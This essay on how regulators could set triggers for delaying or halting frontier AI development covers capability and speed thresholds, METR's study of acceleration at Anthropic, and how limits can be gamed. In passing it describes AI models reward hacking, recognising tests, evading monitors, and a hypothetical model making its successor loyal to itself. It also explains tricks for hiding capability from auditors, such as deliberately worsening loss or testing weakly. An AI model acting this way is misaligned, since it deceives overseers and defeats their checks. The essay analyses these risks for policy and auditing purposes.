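Bank regulators also have a method for combining indicators through judgement. The countercyclical buffer is extra capital, normally up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, that banks must build up when lending grows dangerously fast. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) gives every country the same starting point, the credit-to-GDP gap. This gap measures how far private debt, as a percentage of GDP, exceeds its long-term trend.

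The suggested buffer is zero when the gap is below 2 percentage points and reaches its maximum at 10. It rises in a straight line in between, so the suggested buffer is 1.25% at a gap of 6 points. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, chose these values by comparing missed crises with false alarms in past data. It wanted the lower threshold to give two or three years' warning without requiring extra capital in normal times.

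This would have worked well in Britain, where the gap passed 2 points in 2004 and reached 10 in the third quarter of 2006, a year before the crisis began. It would have failed in Germany, where the gap averaged about −11 points in the year before the crisis. German banks got into trouble through their dealings abroad, which a measure of domestic lending doesn't cover.

Because of such failures, the buffer doesn't follow the gap automatically. The Basel Committee's current guidance, *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), requires national authorities to calculate the gap and publish it regularly, but the gap needn't dominate their decision. They should check whether other evidence agrees with it, such as property prices and surveys of lending conditions, and whether the gap might be misleading. For instance, it can rise because GDP has fallen, even if nobody is borrowing more. Authorities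 may set a different buffer from the one the gap suggests, but they should explain what information they used and how it led to their decision.

An AI regulator could work in the same way. It might publish a standard calculation for each frontier model, such as the probability in the worked example, along with every input. Officials could depart from the result, for example if they learned that the evaluators had used poor tools, but they would have to give their reasons publicly. This approach would suit the European Commission's power to designate models below its compute threshold, which has no standard calculation to start from.

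The main risk of relying on judgement is that officials may put off an unpopular decision. The Basel Committee advises authorities to review the buffer at least every quarter, partly so that it is in place before lending falls. An AI regulator would also need to review its decision after any substantial round of RL, without waiting for the next quarterly review.

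## What should trigger a delay or a halt in development?

The bank supervisors' standard calculation leads to one action, a change in required capital. An AI regulator can ask for a report, order tests, demand tighter security, delay a model or halt development, and these differ enormously in cost. By the cost formula, the more a mistaken action would cost, the more probable the danger should be before the regulator takes it. A reasonable matching might look like this:

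| Action | Reading that could justify it | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | FLOP count or AI research spending above the first filter | Both fall below the filter |
| Testing | A model above the filter, an unusually low loss, or a large round of RL since the last test | A thorough test, until the next round of training |
| Tighter security | A forecast that the model will be clearly stronger than any already tested | Tests that find no dangerous abilities |
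| Delay | A dangerous ability without adequate safeguards, or progress too fast for safeguards to be ready in time | Working safeguards, or a set date |
| Halt | Signs that the developer can't control its models | Good evidence that it has found and fixed the cause |

Tighter security costs more than testing but has to start on weaker evidence, because a thief could copy the model before anyone has tested it. The regulator has to base the decision to tighten security on the planned FLOP count and the forecast loss.

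A halt can apply to a single model rather than a whole company. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a hypothetical case in which a developer catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to the model instead of to people. Slowing all research would probably help, but withdrawing that model until there is a remedy would be better.

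In its latest delay, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January, at least six weeks later, to improve the model's security and alignment. It had already disclosed the decision in its October prospectus, as Tech Trenches notes. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), no incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress. That may be a sensible decision for a company to make about itself, but a regulator couldn't impose the same delay on a competitor, because no published threshold determines when it starts or ends.

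### Level or speed?

A trigger can depend on the level of capability, such as a certain score on an index, or on the speed of progress, such as a doubling of the yearly gain. The level is more closely tied to harm, because a model that can't help anyone build a weapon is no more dangerous for having improved quickly. But speed determines how long people have to prepare. Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down so that "risk prevention has time to keep up", partly because he thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026.

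A regulator can combine the two by working backwards from the danger:

trigger level = dangerous level − speed × preparation time

Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at 200 points on an index, and safeguards against it take nine months to build. If the frontier rises 14 points a year, it gains 10.5 points in those nine months, so work on the safeguards has to start at 189.5. If it rises 28 points a year, work has to start at 179. When the best model scores 185, a regulator who assumes the slower rate would still be waiting, but would already be late if the faster rate is correct. In practice nobody knows the dangerous level exactly, so the regulator would also want a margin.

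The speed of progress makes a poor trigger by itself, partly because it takes so long to measure. Suppose each score is accurate to within 2 points, so the difference between two scores is accurate to within 4. A frontier that rises 14 points a year gains 3.5 points in three months, and one that rises twice as fast gains 7. The regulator might measure the first gain as high as 7.5 and the second as low as 3, so a result between those numbers could come from either rate. After a year the regulator can easily tell the two rates apart, but by then the faster frontier has risen 28 points.

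A speed trigger also needs a baseline. If the baseline is last year's progress, a developer that keeps up a dangerous pace for a year no longer looks fast. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration avoids this problem by using the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. People can still disagree about how fast progress was then, and that disagreement matters a good deal.

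### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence on speed comes from inside one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on eleven weeks of work, from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equal to about two and a half full-time people, and METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models. The team could see:

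- benchmark scores for models Anthropic hadn't released
- the compute that went into each kind of training
- past improvements in algorithmic efficiency
- headcount, and spending on AI agents

It also interviewed about 15 members of staff. Anthropic turned down a small number of requests for data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It used several kinds of evidence, but the main public figure comes from comparing the growth of AECI scores before and after October 2025. The answer varies with the method:

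| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it) |
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores of all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's own estimate when it released Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |

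METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, though compute may still have contributed. A regulator who watched only FLOP counts would therefore have missed the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but says other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told the team that they mostly use AI as an assistant and that it rarely does research entirely by itself.

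Some of the evidence is weak. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had put little effort into them and because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

METR also says its main estimate could be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison. It may be too low because some growth rates had risen again recently, and because AECI has sometimes understated how much models' real-world effects have grown. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't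 confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

The result is somewhat more believable because, according to Mowshowitz, METR's evaluators hadn't expected substantial acceleration. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to publish its overall conclusions about risk. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and publishing them could give other developers "a road map" for going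 faster.

McCandlish gives a fair reason for keeping the evidence from the public, but it doesn't apply to a regulator that can keep secrets. A developer would probably challenge an order to halt in court, and an agency could hardly defend the order with a redacted report. Any law that uses speed as a trigger should therefore give the agency the full report. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress could already subpoena it.

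### Why the public trend looks different

On Epoch AI's public index, the frontier has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. That single rate covers both sides of METR's dividing line in October 2025, so it appears to conflict with a doubling of the pace. Part of the difference comes from the choice of baseline. Epoch AI attributes the whole field's earlier acceleration to reasoning models, which arrived during the period that METR treats as normal. If Anthropic started large-scale RL later than OpenAI, some of its recent speed-up would be catching up. The smaller speed-up for all developers, 1.4 times, fits this explanation, but METR suggests instead that Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

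Unreleased models also matter because delays in releasing them can hide how fast capability is improving. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by 28 points a year and the company always releases models three months after training. The public index also rises 28 points a year, so it understates the company's current level but not its rate of improvement. If the delay grows from three months to six over the course of a year, though, the public sees only nine months of progress that year, or 21 points. Even with a constant three-month delay, the index would miss any acceleration that began within the last three months.

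Anthropic had three internal models during METR's study. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says that the last finished training in September or October. Mowshowitz thinks that, from the public models alone, one could have argued that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. Including the internal models rules that out and raises the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 times.

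Release delays also depend on company decisions that have little to do with the speed of progress. Tech Trenches recounts that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026. By the end of November, the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. That pause may well protect the public, but it will also make progress look slower in public data while research continues inside the company. A trigger based on the speed of progress or the level of capability therefore has to use scores from internal models.

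Even with those scores, we couldn't tell whether a rule that applied at exactly twice the old rate had been triggered, because METR's estimates fall on both sides of two. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, leaves a similar doubt. It agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This combination of low risk and worryingly fast progress seems to justify more frequent tests and urgent work on safeguards, and perhaps a delay if the safeguards weren't going to be ready, but it wouldn't justify a halt.

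### Anthropic's three measures

Capability scores show acceleration only after it has happened. Anthropic published three measures in September 2026 that could give earlier warning: the share of its research done by AI, oversight of agents, and the division of compute.

Claude led 26% of the research. A rising share would suggest that progress is about to speed up. If AI did its part of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would run 1.35 times as fast at a 26% share as it would with no AI, twice as fast at 50%, and ten times as fast at 90%. An increase of ten percentage points therefore matters far more when the share is already high. The calculation leaves out Claude's help with research that people still lead, which METR was told accounts for most of the acceleration.

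A trigger based on AI's share of the work also depends on which work is counted. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker, but it leads only about a quarter of the research. A trigger based on code would have gone off long before one based on research leadership. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, who extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Extrapolating that far from one company's self-reported figures is risky, but Todd's projection shows how little time a regulator might have between an early warning and full automation.

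Of the three measures, oversight of agents is the closest to a trigger for a halt. It is a good indication of whether anyone would notice if the models misbehaved, though a poor one of how capable they are. If people checked less of what agents do while the agents led more of the research, the regulator would have a reason to restrict the agents immediately, even if every capability score stayed the same.

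Safety research received 6% of research compute in the week that Anthropic measured. A falling share during rapid progress would suggest that safety work isn't keeping up, but one week's figure can't show whether the share is falling, and the amount of compute used doesn't show whether the safety research works. The 6% also can't be compared directly with the AI Futures Project's proposed minimums for safety, which start at about 5% and later rise to 25%, because those are shares of a company's total compute. If research used half of Anthropic's compute, 6% of research compute would be only 3% of the total.

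### Amodei's proposals

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) sets out principles for a law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. According to the details quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a developer that trains a significantly more capable model couldn't use it to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. Safety work would be exempt. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on itself.

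The wait has more effect as AI research gets faster. If a new generation of models takes a year to build, a three-month wait would lengthen the cycle by at most a quarter. If AI cuts the cycle to one month, the same wait could stretch it to four. The real effect is smaller because the developer can keep using its previous model in the meantime. Lifland projects that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. He expects Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining to cause a delay of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. These are medians from a very uncertain forecasting model, and the figures for the longer wait generously assume that it starts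 in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

Amodei would add standards linked to capability. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers these to limits on compute. A government agency would set capability thresholds and could block the training or use of a model that reached one without matching improvements in safety and security. He proposes no values for the thresholds. Their main advantage over a compute threshold is that they would apply equally to a model with a small FLOP count. But blocking a model's training requires a forecast of its capabilities. Loss could help with that forecast, even if it never became the limit that Pachocki wants.

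### The AI Futures Project's options

The AI Futures Project starts with the simplest measure, a temporary pause in improving frontier models, which could last until a more flexible measure was ready. A regulator could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers.

A less drastic option is to require companies to devote perhaps 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. They would publish nearly all of the safety work. Auditors then wouldn't have to decide what really counts as safety research, because a company has little reason to hide capability research among results its competitors can read. The government would monitor capability scores and adjust the shares if models improved faster or slower than intended.

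The group would apply these shares around the point when AI can fully automate software engineering, which it defines as when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. No company will ever face that choice, so a regulator would need a substitute, such as the share of engineering work that AI completes without help.

A third option restricts which models can help with AI research. The group's best guess is a rule allowing only models that finished training at least nine months ago. A more complicated version would allow only models below a certain ECI score. Compared with fixed compute shares, the age rule would slow progress less at first and more later, when models are more capable and extra time is more valuable. It would also give the public access to most models before they could help build their successors.

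The group would ideally limit risk itself, for instance to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by outside assessors. That limit is far from strict, since three companies at 1% a month would reach a combined chance of about 40% in 17 months. Nobody currently knows how to estimate this risk, either. Lifland, writing in December, thinks this kind of rule is wrong for now and prefers limits on the compute that companies use for AI research.

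### How the triggers compare

Most of these proposals don't say what should happen when indicators disagree. The last column gives what their design seems to imply:

| Proposal | What starts it | What ends it | If another indicator disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's wait | A new model is significantly more capable | 60 to 90 days pass | An agency can extend the wait |
| Capability-linked standards | A model reaches a capability threshold | Safety and security improve to match | Low compute doesn't exempt the model; weak test results do |
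| Compute shares | AI can roughly automate software engineering | The regulator relaxes the shares | If scores rise too fast, the shares tighten |
| ECI cap on research models | A model scores above the cap | The regulator raises the cap | A specialist in AI research may stay below it |
| Only older models for research | A model finishes training | Nine months pass | Nothing changes |
| Compute ceiling | Planned compute reaches the ceiling | The regulator raises the ceiling | A strong model below it goes ahead |

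A compute ceiling can apply to one training run or to all of a company's AI research. A ceiling on single runs looks weak after METR's study, in which Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute. Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any run above 10²⁶ FLOP. A ceiling on all research compute would be harder to get around, because experiments and AI research assistants need chips too. Both kinds are easy to apply before training starts, but neither has a set point at which it should be raised, so the regulator would need other evidence, such as signs of better safeguards, to decide when to raise it.

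The age rule has the advantage of becoming stricter as progress accelerates, without anyone having to settle whether the speed-up is 1.4 times or 1.9. A nine-month-old model is 10.5 points behind the frontier if progress runs at 14 points a year, and 21 points behind if it runs at 28. Amodei's wait, which is also based on time, has a similar advantage, although he would still need a test for "significantly" more capable. The age rule needs only the date when training finished and auditors who can see which models a company uses for research.

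A fixed waiting period ends on schedule no matter what anyone has learned. If a model showed signs on day 80 of a 90-day wait that it could escape its developer's monitoring, the wait would still end ten days later unless an agency had the power to extend it. A time rule therefore works better when combined with a standard based on capability. The wait would apply to every significant new model, and the standard would hold back the few that turned out to be dangerous.

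### Those who want no limit, and those who want a full stop

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express. In Freedom Bunker's article, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it off. He also argues that companies rich enough to employ many lawyers would write the rules to keep competitors out.

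His point about officials is strongest against the proposals that depend on judgement. The AI Futures Project concedes that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, whereas a rule on compute applies equally to everyone and makes favouritism easier to notice. The age rule has the same advantage. His point about competitors is weaker because Amodei's law would cover only frontier companies, though it could still discourage a smaller company from becoming one.

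Other critics think the proposals do far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car rather than slow down a bit. He is scathing about the 14-day wait. Even if six more generations of Claude separated the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous abilities, which he considers optimistic, six waits would total only 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months.

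People who hold this view think existing measurements already justify a halt, so they consider most of the debate about triggers irrelevant. Lifland takes a similar position. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China, and to resume slowly only if China seems determined to race regardless. He thinks getting the risk very low will take many years. Amodei answers that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might get ahead and AI will bring great benefits. He also believes developers can build AI safely.

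How long America could halt alone matters to this disagreement. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up, longer than its raw lag of four to eight months, because Chinese companies depend partly on American models and methods. A one-sided halt could therefore give developers time to fix a specific fault, such as a monitor that models have learned to evade. If Lifland is right that alignment needs many years, a one-sided halt would be much too short, and a long enough halt would require an agreement with China.

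Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find that out. Anthropic could answer by naming in advance the result that would make it stop, such as its monitoring repeatedly failing to catch its own agents in planned tests.

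## How do developers respond to a limit, and how can the readings be kept honest?

Once a company names a test result that would make it stop, its staff have a reason to avoid that result. They can avoid it by making the model safer or by changing the test. This is a case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

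### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes regressional Goodhart as M = G + ξ, where the measure M is the goal G plus some error ξ. Choosing the highest reading therefore tends to select errors that raise the score. Suppose a developer trains many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best benchmark score. If ability and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a version that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better in ability. This kind of Goodhart effect is the easiest to correct, because anyone who knows the usual size of the errors can discount the score.

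In extremal Goodhart, people pursue a measure so hard that they leave the range in which it tracked the goal. FLOP counts were a fair guide to ability among models built in similar ways. But a developer trying to get the most ability out of each operation may build a distilled model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning (RL), whose ability is hard to judge from its FLOP count.

In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure doesn't advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a model that scores answers during training may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Training another model to raise those scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

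Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone manipulates the measure. In reward hacking, for example, a model rewarded for passing an automatic check learns to pass it without doing the task. The models in the 2022 experiments were too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately. By 2026, reward hacking was common enough that the security startup Gray Swan built a benchmark for it.

How badly a measure fails depends on its rare, large errors. With normally distributed errors, a higher reading still means more of the goal on average. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, most of the top readings come from enormous errors, and among those a higher reading goes with less of the goal. Manipulation can easily produce errors of that size. A regulator should therefore be suspicious of a reading that is far more reassuring than the other evidence about the model.

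### Three responses to a limit

A developer that wants to get past a limit without becoming safer can change the number but not the model, move its effort to something the limit doesn't measure, or save up progress until the limit ends. Each indicator is open to all three:

| Indicator | Changing the number | Moving effort elsewhere | Saving up progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Splitting or relabelling training | Distillation, longer reasoning | Idle chips and more efficient methods |
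| Capability scores | Weak testing, or training towards the benchmark | Abilities the tests leave out | Strong base models that still lack RL |
| Spending | Accounting choices | Cheaper methods | Cash and chip contracts |
| Pretraining loss | Making the model predict the test text worse | RL | Unused pretraining methods |

The simplest way for developers to respond to a compute limit is to stop training just below it. Regulators could look for this in the reported totals. Without a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, about as many models should fall between 8 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ as between 10²⁵ and 1.25 × 10²⁵, since both ranges cover the same ratio. A surplus of models just below the threshold would suggest that developers are deliberately staying under it, though with so few models the surplus would have to be large to count as evidence.

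*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) covers less obvious ways around a limit. Ansari summarises them as doing further training that stays under the threshold by itself, reusing a larger model's abilities, enlarging a model after the counted training, and shifting computation from training to use. Companies do most of these things for ordinary commercial reasons, so a regulator could seldom prove that a company meant to evade a rule. It makes more sense to write counting rules that give the same total whatever the motive.

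*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for rules on counting cost and compute, which should leave little room for gaming without discouraging companies from reducing risk. These aims can conflict. Counting compute for safety training towards a limit gives developers a reason to do less of it, but exempting it gives them a reason to label other work as safety training. Tech Trenches criticises Anthropic's 14-day wait because the company itself decides what counts as exempt safety work. A spending limit has the same weakness, because a company can book spending on the same chips as research or as serving customers.

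Capability scores are unusual because developers have reasons to push them both up and down. High scores attract customers, which encourages developers to train towards the benchmark, but a limit gives them a reason to test weakly so that scores stay low. A regulator can therefore compare what a company tells it with what the company tells customers and investors. For example, a firm that advertises its model as the best at finding software flaws would struggle to convince the regulator that the same model is poor at hacking.

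Loss may be the easiest number to change. In 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan warns that a developer could adjust training to worsen the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. If it assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite, but the model could still be extremely capable.

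A less extreme version would also hide progress. Suppose one token in 200 contains a Z, and the model gives each of these a probability of one in a million. Each contributes −ln(0.000001), or about 13.8, so together they add 13.8 ÷ 200, or about 0.07, to the average loss. At OpenAI's rate of improvement before 2026, that would hide about three years of progress.

Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice anything so crude. They are less sure about changes a company might make for good engineering reasons, such as using an unusual tokenizer or training a model to predict several tokens at once. Either could make the loss worse or impossible to compare.

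### Would a limit on pretraining make RL more dangerous?

Kaplan also expects that companies under a pretraining limit would do more RL, which he considers riskier. RL trains models in environments, which are simulated tasks with a scoring rule, and a flawed environment rewards behaviour that nobody wanted. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments and some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan also cites a fall in Anthropic's misalignment scores as the pretrained base model grew, though he calls this evidence preliminary.

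Those scores are weak support for his claim. They come from four models at one company, the models may also have had different kinds and amounts of RL, and the total drop is about 16%. Even if a larger base makes a model better behaved, it doesn't follow that more RL makes its behaviour worse. A direct test would be to train copies of one base model with different amounts of RL and compare their behaviour. Anthropic could make a rough start by comparing Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have the same pretraining loss.

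The incidents are more direct evidence about RL, but bad environments seem more to blame than RL itself. Gray Swan's results fit that reading. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, GPT-6.2 Astra had a reward hacking rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 had rates of 4.1%, and several competitors' models had rates of 10% or more. Since every major developer uses RL, the difference must come largely from how they use it or what else they do. The rates are rough, though, because the test is small and some models may have recognised it.

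Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) notes that most arguments in this debate are qualitative. It introduces a method for measuring which pressures in RL make a trait more common. The method could eventually show how much of the risk would go away with better environments.

The shift could also make models easier to monitor. Stronger base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a company that makes up for a weaker base with RL and long written reasoning might get a model that is more narrowly optimised for scores but easier to monitor. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

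Companies turned to RL because it worked, before anyone proposed a limit. A limit on pretraining would strengthen their existing incentive to use RL. How much more RL it would lead to depends on whether companies are already doing as much as they usefully can.

### Overhang

Under a limit, a company's researchers can keep discovering methods that the company isn't yet allowed to use. This unused progress is called an overhang. Lorica notes that Anthropic raises this problem too, since labs could spend the wait finding better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues point out that someone might leak or steal the methods, which would speed up other developers. A company that breaks the limit, or waits for it to end, could also catch up very quickly.

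Suppose a capability becomes dangerous 20 index points above today's frontier, and the frontier rises 14 points a year. Without a limit, developers reach that level in about 17 months. Suppose instead that a limit holds the frontier still for a year, and developers then advance at 28 points a year until they are back on the old trend. They reach the dangerous level after about 21 months. The limit delays them by three to four months, but they cover the last ten points in about four months instead of nine.

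Whether this is worth it depends on what people need the time for. A company can use the quiet year to improve its security against theft, but researchers who need to study models that are almost dangerous would have less time than before. Larsen and colleagues similarly reply to the objection that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress later does more damage than the extra time does good. They add that the burst may never come, because the limit might last or the regulator might lift it gradually.

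Nearly every proposal for slowing AI down creates some overhang. If companies move chips from research to serving customers, they can move them back, and if they delay releases, finished models pile up. A limit on loss creates somewhat less overhang than a limit on all capabilities, because companies can keep using their progress in RL. If the limit also covered research on pretraining methods, as Larsen and colleagues would like, auditors would have to watch small experiments as well as large training runs.

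### What people have actually observed

Most of these responses have been predicted but not yet observed. No law or agreement limits pretraining loss, so no developer has had a regulatory reason to worsen it. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but efficient training also saves money, so this isn't evidence that Anthropic was avoiding a threshold. Developers did move to RL, but not in response to a rule. Reward hacking is well documented in models, but that doesn't show that companies also exploit flawed scoring.

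Companies have visibly responded by restricting the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative in its study of the company, and OpenAI is in a public dispute with one of its evaluators about access. A regulator should probably worry about these restrictions first, since nobody can detect the other responses without good access.

### Private tests and auditors who read the code

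Developers can't train towards a test they haven't seen. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own measures instead of checking the ones a company prefers, and that they protect their criteria from gaming. The tests also have to change because, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains, an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

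Changing the tests makes it harder to compare scores with a fixed threshold. Evaluators can run a few older models on every new test to place the new tasks on the old scale. A third party that held a shared text for measuring loss could do the same, regularly replacing part of the text and publishing the losses of some reference models each time. It could also collect more text than OpenAI's small test set contains.

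Private tests don't stop a developer from making a model look weak. To detect this, Larsen and colleagues want technically skilled auditors to read the pretraining algorithms and datasets. The auditors might also train the model a little further to bring out anything the company had hidden. In the letter Z case, training on a small amount of ordinary text would probably restore the letter and sharply reduce the loss, which wouldn't happen with a model that was bad at prediction. But a developer might find training data whose effect is hard to undo, so if further training didn't improve the model, that wouldn't prove it was weak.

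### Checking compute from outside

Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures, and that none has set up an independent technical check. Some checks are possible now. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that a cloud provider's records put an upper bound on any single training run, even if the provider doesn't know what the customer was doing. A customer who rents 20,000 A100 chips for 60 days can perform at most 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations on them, which rules out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on those chips but not one of 10²⁵.

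The bound fails if the customer also uses its own chips or another provider's. Inspectors can visit a company's data centres, and electricity use shows roughly how much computing happens there, but neither shows how much went into one model. Software can tell training from other work with about 95% accuracy using signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

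Chips that securely count their own operations would be more precise, but they don't exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough were in use. For most of this decade, then, regulators will have to combine rough outside checks with access to the developer's records.

| Indicator | What outsiders can check today | What they have to take on trust |
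|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A ceiling for rented chips; the rough size of data centres | The total for one model, and what counted as training |
| Pretraining loss | Almost nothing without the base model | Nearly everything |
| Capability scores | Results for public models, by rerunning the tests | Unreleased models, and versions without safeguards |
| Money | A listed company's audited accounts | The split between capability, safety and customer work |

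Where outsiders have to trust a report, penalties can make lying less attractive. A fine deters only if it is larger than the gain from lying divided by the chance of detection. If a false report spares a company a delay that would cost it $1 billion, and auditors catch one false report in five, the fine has to exceed $5 billion. If they catch four in five, it only has to exceed $1.25 billion. Giving auditors better access raises the chance of detection, so a law can work with smaller fines, which courts and legislatures are more likely to accept. SB 53 already forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, but enforcing that ban still requires someone to detect them.

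### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access to an AI company. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators who would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the division of compute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September 2026, and on November 16 the company announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

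Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that the pilot soon led to a dispute over its scope. Apollo was to send six people for four months to find out, among other things, whether training had encouraged models to work secretly against their developers. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had reduced the scope to part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, called this a misrepresentation. He said that evaluators had access to the company's largest RL run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and could ask for more.

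Neither of them has named a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. But the terms favour the company by letting it withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons and redact Apollo's final report. Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, predicts that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. An inconclusive report would still be useful, as long as regulators don't treat it as a clean result.

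Agreeing in advance on what auditors can see would help. Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels for audits. At the lowest, which was the best existing practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more private information and assess the company as a whole. Only at the highest could they rule out serious deception, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible. An auditor's report should state its assurance level so readers know how much depends on the company's word.

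Auditors also need to be independent. Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They want standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and they propose a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

### The White House Accord

The current American arrangement for outside audit is voluntary. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, using Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

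- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed

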